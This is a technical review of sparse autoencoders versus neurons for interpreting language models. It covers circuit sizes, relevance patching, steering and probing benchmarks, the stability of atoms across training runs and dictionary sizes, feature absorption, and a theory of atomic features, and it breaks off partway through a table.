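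Fewer than 100 SAE atoms explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Ablating a few atoms was also enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers rated the atoms as significantly more interpretable than the neurons. These results were strong evidence for atoms and fitted the view that neurons are too polysemantic to be useful.

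But the neurons that Marks and colleagues tested were coordinates of the same outputs and residual stream on which they had trained the SAEs. Their comparison therefore left out the MLP's hidden units, the neurons most likely to do well.

The headline figure also makes the circuits look tidier than they are. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node so that they could label every node in the circuit. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. It still suggested an understandable mechanism, in which some entries detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause after it, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

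### The cost of reconstruction

An SAE doesn't rebuild an activation exactly. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the true activation is $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, and the model's later layers may use the error $\epsilon$. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance, but variance is a poor measure of how much the error matters to the model. If the subject's grammatical number accounts for 1% of the variance, a reconstruction that explains only the other 99% is useless for choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

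Marks and colleagues kept the model intact by letting circuits include the error as a node. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely hurt the circuits' performance, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. So part of what a circuit of atoms explains may depend on nodes that nobody can name. Error nodes also distort the count, because each is an entire vector but counts as one node, just as a single neuron does.

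Neurons leave no reconstruction error, because their columns in the down-projection, weighted by their activations, add up exactly to the MLP's output. This sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions form an overcomplete dictionary with 3.5 times as many entries as dimensions. The model has already learned this dictionary, so researchers don't have to train one.

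The drawback is that nearly all of these neurons are active on every token. But most of them may make no difference to a particular task, so the circuit for that task can be small even when the activation vector is dense.

### Two changes that make neuron circuits small

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They selected nodes using 300 sentence pairs of each kind and tested the circuits on 40 others. For comparison, they used SAEs from Llama Scope with eight times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions.

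They first changed where they read the neurons. Suppose a neuron's column in the down-projection is $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$. Before the down-projection, the neuron's contribution is one number, so a circuit can include it with one node. Afterwards, the contribution is spread over four coordinates, and a circuit must include all four to preserve it. In Llama, it can be spread over 4,096. Each coordinate also sums contributions from all the layer's neurons, so including it brings in much that is unrelated to the task.

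This change alone produced the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier, with similar faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues found about the same reduction in Gemma 2 2B and a substantial one in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits after the change.

They then replaced integrated gradients with *relevance patching*, or RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published as *RelP* (2025) and which Arora and colleagues had developed at the same time. It estimates each node's effect as follows:

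1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights, the divisors in its normalisation steps and the factor by which each activation function scales its input.
2. Treat all these recorded numbers as constants when computing gradients, so that most of the model becomes linear for this input.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together.
4. Multiply each node's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

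The halving prevents double counting. A neuron in Llama computes $h = s \cdot g \cdot u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different readings of the residual stream and $s$ is the recorded scaling factor. If $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and $s = 0.88$, then $h$ is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its gradient assigns 5.3 to $g$ and another 5.3 to $u$, which together are twice the activation. Halving both brings the total back to 5.3.

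RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this experiment. Arora and colleagues used the simplified gradients only to search for nodes, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

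The experiments in *RelP* also support the method. Its estimates matched the effects of directly replacing activations more closely than those of the ordinary gradient method, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But the advantage may depend on the kind of node. When Arora and colleagues tested RelP on a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler gradient method.

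The tie between neurons and SAEs is a good result for neurons, because the SAE circuits could include error nodes and the neuron circuits had none. It largely removes the argument from Marks and colleagues that neurons need far larger circuits. But a circuit of MLP neurons leaves the attention blocks intact, so it doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. RelP also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on which tokens an attention head attends to.

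Subject-verb agreement is also a convenient task because the sentences follow templates, with the subject and verb in fixed positions. Arora and colleagues got similar results when they selected nodes without using the paired sentences, which is closer to how one would study ordinary text. But they still used the same templates, and the model only had to choose between two forms of a verb.

A small circuit can also consist of neurons that are hard to name. Neurons in Llama can have substantial activations of either sign, and the researchers described each sign separately. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron with the highest score at the last word had positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Its role in English agreement makes sense, but a test made only of English sentences can't show what it does in Russian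 text.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next asked whether neurons could also explain a task with an intermediate step. They chose one that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

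Lindsey and colleagues had used a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it replaces the MLP's computation and not just its result. In the cross-layer version, an entry takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single entry can therefore replace a feature that the model passes on through many layers. The researchers used these entries to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how the entries active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. Their graph for the Dallas question had groups of entries for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin".

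Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced its answer with RelP. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. Using automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful ones and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
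|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | No separate description reported |
| Say a capital | 4 | Includes the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested the groups by multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. This is much better evidence for the groups' roles than the descriptions alone, although the researchers chose the constant separately for each group.

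Arora and colleagues varied the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group from zero to twice its normal value on 50 such questions. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore seems to help with the step from a state to its capital for many states.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units, so the steps are less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder. But the match doesn't show that neurons explain the computation as well as transcoder entries do, because nobody compared the two on the same model. Another Anthropic paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), did include neurons as a baseline, but selected them by the size of their activations instead of their estimated effect on the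 answer. Arora and colleagues consider this an unfair test of neurons.

Human choices also shaped the tidy result. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, fewer than a tenth of those traced, because their descriptions made sense. They had also removed 12 neurons by hand from all their case studies because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. They were always active and seemed to provide nothing specific to the task. Such filtering is a reasonable way to make a circuit readable, but it leaves out neurons that the method scored highly.

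Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found a neuron whose effect on the answer separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. As a control, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter in decimal arithmetic, and found no good ones. But the automatic descriptions of the last-digit neurons mostly mentioned dates or numbers in general rather than last digits. Some neurons also had a strong effect for two different digits, such as 6 and 7, so one neuron did not always correspond to one feature.

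### Why small circuits are still hard to read

Two hundred nodes are a small number for a language model, but a person would still find them hard to understand, especially with the connections between them. In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues considered up to 500,000 edges among 1,000 neurons. They had to keep about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80%, far too many to list as an explanation. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

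Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups neurons automatically and uses a language model to describe each group. The researchers applied it to the state capitals and to cases in which a model gives harmful medical advice. If the method works, names would apply to groups of neurons chosen for a task rather than to single neurons. Hu and colleagues similarly found that matching a human concept often took dozens of dictionary entries.

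On current evidence, circuits made of atoms are no longer clearly smaller than circuits made of neurons, and neurons give a clearly more exact account of the computation. Atoms may still be easier to name, since comparisons of individual names have generally favoured them and Arora and colleagues did not repeat the crowdworker ratings with MLP activations.

### Steering and detecting known concepts

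Researchers have also tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. In these tests, the main baseline is usually a direction learned from labelled examples rather than a neuron.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two tasks with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In *detection*, a method had to recognise text that contained a given concept. In *steering*, it had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers, and supervised methods could learn each concept from 144 examples.

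| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means, one of the simplest supervised directions, is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It beat the SAE on both tasks, even though Wu and colleagues had taken the concepts from a published list of labels for those SAEs, which should have favoured the SAE.

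The last two rows suggest that bad names explain most of the SAE's poor score on detection. Choosing a latent using labelled examples instead of its name raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A latent can therefore detect a concept well even if its atom doesn't produce that concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatically generated names often concerned single tokens and missed more abstract concepts.

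In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for entries whose latents were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and adjusted the steering strength for each one. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these entries worked about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

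This shows that some atoms have the effect their names suggest, which the low average in *AxBench* could easily hide. It is weaker evidence for SAEs in general, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, while *AxBench* sampled from the list of labels. Prompting also worked better with the new labels, so part of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. However, SAEs closed most of the gap with prompting in how well the answers included the concept, which simpler concepts alone would not explain.

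SAEs do worse in probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained some ordinary classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on a small selection of SAE latents. They expected the latents to help most when there were few examples or many wrong labels, since a classifier based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

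Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and uses the best one. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but making SAE classifiers available slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or unbalanced. For wrong labels, and for test data that differed from the training data, the researchers compared individual classifiers directly, and ordinary ones did better. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they reported that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

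Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that the classifier had not seen in training. An ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

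One of their tests connects this failure to reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and it also did significantly worse on the new tricks. This classifier could use every atom, so the problem was not just that 20 latents were too few. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent. They drew a cautious conclusion, since the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, but the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. (Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both probing studies, so the two are not fully independent.)

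### Finding unknown concepts

These tests all start from a concept the researcher already knows, and *Position* (2025) argues that this makes them the wrong place to look for the value of SAEs. If someone can supply labelled examples of harmful requests, a supervised method has an obvious advantage. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concepts matter, for example when an auditor is looking for the sources of a model's bias or a medical researcher is looking for new predictors of disease.

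Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the SAE entries in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the job. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Nobody had to specify gender in advance or provide examples that separated it from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this case doesn't show that the task required an SAE.

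Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They found the latents helpful but thought that, with more time, they could probably have found these differences without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when simple baselines found the same kinds of problems in their datasets.

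SAEs lose to supervised directions, but they are still worth considering for finding unknown concepts because they need no labelled examples. This is a weaker reason to prefer them to neurons, which don't need labelled examples either. Arora and colleagues found the intermediate step through Texas by tracing neurons and reading their descriptions. To choose between the two for discovery, researchers would need to search for a model's hidden property using described neurons and using SAE latents, and count how often each search succeeds.

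## Do the same atoms return when the dictionary is retrained or enlarged?

An SAE's initial weights are random and the researcher chooses its dictionary size, so neither is a property of the language model. If the model represents French text along one direction, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn that direction too, under a different entry number. If it doesn't, the name "French text" applies to an entry in only one dictionary, and two teams studying the same model can't easily compare their lists of features.

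### Matching atoms across dictionaries

A dictionary's atoms have no fixed order, so researchers first have to match each atom with its counterpart in the other dictionary. They can compare the atoms or the encoder vectors by cosine similarity, or run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the latents, as Bricken and colleagues did when they compared two models. These measures mostly agree for close matches, though they don't have to, because similar atoms can have latents that activate differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Among pairs of atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.5, atom similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in latent similarity.

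Researchers also need a rule for pairing atoms across the two dictionaries. The simplest rule matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. If the first dictionary has two atoms for Hebrew and the second has one, both get the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which would leave one of the two Hebrew atoms without a good partner. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched atoms, with an intersection over union of 0.978.

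The threshold for counting two atoms as the same matters more. Most of these studies require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, but the two atoms may still need different names. Suppose one dictionary has perpendicular atoms for French and for recipes, and another has a single atom halfway between them for French recipes. That atom's latent might be inactive on French poetry, but its similarity with each of the other two atoms is 0.707, so it counts as a match for either at a threshold of 0.7, though not at 0.8.

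No similarity threshold suits every model. Leask and colleagues chose theirs by adding atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. For GPT-2, atoms whose similarity to their nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary was above 0.7 tended to be redundant. For Gemma 2 2B, the same test gave a threshold of 0.4.

### Changing only the random start

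Early results were encouraging. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that their training runs were robust to changes in the random seed, the number that sets the random starting point. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, they found a match above 0.7 for 94% of atoms.

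Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the seed differed. They counted an entry as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same entry in the other SAE when comparing atoms and when comparing encoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this criterion, 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 entries on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

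Training SAEs from more random seeds reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the atoms in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Atoms without a counterpart could still have good names. One atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had an average similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

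Paulo and Belrose also found why earlier studies had reported a higher shared fraction. Those studies used small dictionaries and the L1 penalty, both of which raise it. Enlarging the dictionary or allowing more active latents lowered the fraction, while longer training raised it.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the seed for each atom separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries on the residual stream of GPT-2, took one as the reference and computed how often each of its atoms $d_i$ reappeared in the others:

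$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

Here $d_j^{(k)}$ is atom $j$ of SAE $k$. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. (Hu and colleagues' measure of the same name is unrelated to retraining.) The average atom in the main TopK setting reappeared in about 75% of runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia because the model, site and dictionary size differ, and because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

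The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for several types of SAE. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
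| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The old L1 penalty gives the most repeatable atoms and the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK (90.2%) with noticeably more stable atoms, though it uses a few more latents, so the trade-off between stability and reconstruction isn't strict. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK atoms were still unstable.

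### Where the missing atoms go

Although there are many unstable atoms, they matter less to the model than the stable ones. Their latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms. To compensate for this difference when comparing the effects of removing each kind, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Removing the stable atoms still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

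The automatic explanations differed too. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable atoms and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable atoms and 32% for stable ones. The atoms that fail to return mostly respond to word fragments, capitals and punctuation.

An atom can also fail to return because the new SAE divides the same part of the activation space differently. Suppose the activations vary freely within a plane. Three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild any point in it with at most two active latents, and so can three atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest atoms in the two sets have a similarity of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

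Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen. They built the data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but atoms for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable atoms also summarised those of other SAEs well. But the unstable atoms occupied an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of 768, whereas a plane has only two. The researchers accept that their results don't prove this mechanism for every unstable atom.

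### Consistency as a goal

Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a convenient description, one of many that training could produce, and argue that an SAE doesn't provide a list of the features a model truly uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, instead want researchers to routinely measure and improve consistency, because researchers can't build on each other's findings if every run produces new units. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which averages the similarity of matched entries over pairs of runs. With suitable choices of architecture, TopK SAEs on language-model activations scored 0.80.

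An average similarity of 0.80 is possible even when many atoms are missing. If 75% of atoms had a similarity of 0.95 with their partners and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80. So the result is consistent with the finding that a substantial minority of atoms depends on the seed, but it shows that the 30% for Llama isn't typical of every SAE.

Consistency also doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features, since a researcher could get consistent results by always using the same seed. Song and colleagues tried to address this concern using artificial data whose true features were known. They found that their consistency score tracked how well SAEs recovered those features, and that more consistent atoms had more similar explanations.

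Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a control like the one Heap and colleagues used. Detection scores could again be high, but the share of stable atoms collapsed. This is the best evidence that consistency is worth measuring, because retraining revealed a failure that could not be seen from the names.

They also found a fairly simple way to improve a dictionary. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable atoms. However, the method requires training several SAEs to get one. The final training also made some atoms less repeatable again, which suggests that less repeatable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

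### Feature splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary changes its atoms more systematically. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text that split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, researchers could recover the broad feature by combining the narrower ones.

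*Feature absorption* is more troublesome because the broad latent remains but is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first should be active on "lion" but often isn't, because the "lion" latent also encodes that the word starts with L.

Sparsity explains why a first-letter latent can fail to fire on a word like "lion". Let $a_L$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $a_{lion}$ a perpendicular direction, and let the activation for "lion" be $a_L + a_{lion}$. With a separate atom for each direction, the SAE needs two active latents to rebuild this activation. If the atom for "lion" instead points along $a_L + a_{lion}$, one latent is enough, and the first-letter latent can stay off. The first-letter latent still fires on "lake" and "lemon", so its name looks correct to anyone who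 doesn't check "lion". An SAE with atoms for many common words could have many such gaps.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first-letter features in the Gemma Scope SAEs because a word's first letter is easy to check. They trained probes that could use only $k$ latents. For L, the F1 score jumped when $k$ rose from one to two, which means the SAE had split the feature across two latents. For N, one latent did about as well as two. They also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

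These results make it risky to carry a name from one dictionary to another of a different size. An atom for L might still have a high cosine similarity to its counterpart even though it no longer responds to dozens of common words. Matching atoms by their activations would detect some of these changes, but two atoms whose activations correlate at 0.7 can still respond differently to many inputs.

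### Larger dictionaries add and combine

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives what they call *canonical* units, meaning units that are unique (there is only one list), complete (the list leaves nothing out) and atomic (no item on it divides further). They tested completeness with eight GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries and two from Gemma Scope.

Their method, *SAE stitching*, moves entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding an entry improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the researchers swap the entry with its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768 entries. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and its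 nearest neighbours had a similarity of around 0.3. Adding all the unmatched entries reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. So small dictionaries lack some features altogether, and larger ones add new features as well as splitting existing ones.

Some atoms in the larger dictionaries each resembled several atoms in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Sparsity can favour such combinations, as with the single atom for French recipes. A dictionary with separate atoms for three colours and three shapes needs two active atoms to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with an atom for each of the nine combinations needs only one.

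To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data were the 49,152 atoms of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms of its own, called meta-atoms here, and used about four of them to represent each original atom. It decomposed the atom for Albert Einstein into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of an original atom's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini picked that atom out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-atoms were also similar to the atoms of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

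The evidence that atoms can be split into smaller pieces is weaker than the stitching evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the pieces leave out almost half of a typical atom. The multiple-choice test used random alternatives, which makes a latent for Einstein easy to pick out. A model might also give related people similar directions without building Einstein out of "scientist" and "German". The experiments do show that a larger SAE may not contain the smallest pieces. Leask and colleagues doubted that simply training larger SAEs would produce canonical units, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

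### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute this pessimism. They argue that stable atoms may exist even though each SAE finds only some of them, and that larger SAEs should find more. Their theory starts from a postulate, a precise form of the idea that features combine linearly. For every text $x$, the model's representation is

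$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i = A z(x),$$

where the $M$ directions $a_i$ have length 1, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative and at most $K$ of them are above zero. The directions must also satisfy

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. In words, no combination of up to $2K$ atoms may nearly cancel. This rules out two different descriptions of the same vector with $K$ atoms each, which is also the purpose of the coherence condition. The postulate allows no error term, so the atoms must account for the representation exactly.

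By the first theorem, any other dictionary that also satisfies the no-cancelling condition and describes every $f(x)$ exactly must use at least $K$ atoms on some inputs, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ atoms in total. If it has the same $M$ and $K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order. But the theorem doesn't rule out a dictionary with more than $M$ atoms that uses $K$ or more at a time.

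The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, in enough different proportions that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the resulting inputs. For example, if $K = 2$, texts that combine French and code in varying amounts fill part of one plane, and texts that combine French and recipes fill part of another. The two planes meet in a single line, which gives the direction for French. The same condition rules out the "blue square" shortcut, since one atom can't describe mixtures that are sometimes mostly blue and sometimes mostly square.

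Real features are unlikely to meet this condition fully. A word can't start with both A and B, so some sets of atoms never occur together.

### The recovery principle

No one knows $M$ for a real model, and it is probably much larger than any dictionary so far. The second theorem therefore covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. For a dictionary with $m$ entries, let

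$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the total frequency of the atoms that would not fit if the dictionary held only the $m$ most common ones. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where the constant $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. Peng and colleagues call this the *recovery principle*: larger SAEs recover a growing set of the most common atoms.

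Several conditions apply:

1. Every input activates exactly $K$ atoms, and the SAE also uses $K$.
2. No atom always comes with another particular atom, since an SAE couldn't separate them.
3. The strengths of the active atoms vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, without gaps.
4. The SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

The guarantee is also weak. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ falls roughly as $1/m$, and the theorem covers atoms only up to about $i = \sqrt{m/C}$. For a dictionary with 4,096 entries, that is about the first $64/\sqrt{C}$ atoms, a tiny part of the total. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, and they think a stronger theorem may be possible.

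The second condition fails for "lion" and "starts with L", because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". A third theorem covers such hierarchies. In its basic version, each family has one parent atom and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that is active with the parent and another for each child. The theorem guarantees the right pattern of activity but not the exact directions, which the data don't determine in this case.

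This looks like a proof that large SAEs avoid absorption, but it depends on an assumption about strengths. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_p + a_c).$$

The right-hand side is the absorbed solution. If parent and child always have equal strength, the parent's latent, $z_p - z_c$, is zero whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would require the parent's latent to be negative. They acknowledge the difference from earlier work on absorption. Whether real features behave this way has to be tested. For a property such as a word's first letter, which is either present or absent, the strengths might well vary too little for the assumption to hold.

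### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many atoms in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different datasets will share the atoms common in both datasets, and that large enough SAEs will have atoms for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can use to find related texts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on the vectors for about 90 million texts, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

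For the first prediction, they looked for one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with another seed.

| Entries | Gemini atoms found again with another seed | Gemini atoms in every larger SAE | Nemotron atoms in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 72.6% | 69.4% |
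| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 entries therefore remained after five doublings of the dictionary. That share is high given the usual view that atoms keep splitting, but it is also the highest of the three sizes in the table. Sparsity also affects the result, as retraining the source SAEs with $k = 128$ lowered the shares for 4,096 entries to 58.7% and 63.6%.

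For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on five collections of text. Between pairs of these SAEs, 26–59% of atoms matched. At most 15% of directions from PCA, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, matched, and usually almost none did. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its weaker directions can change completely after small changes in the data. Some of the five collections also overlapped. But at these sizes, many atoms fail to match even when only the seed changes, so part of the disagreement between SAEs probably doesn't come from the data.

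The third prediction concerned word prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, the researchers chose the latent that detected it best on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Average F1 scores were highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 entries at every level, from continents down to countries and from kingdoms down to genera. The clearest example is the latent for words starting with A, and the table shows the share of words it detected for each of four two-letter beginnings.

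| Entries | $k$ | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
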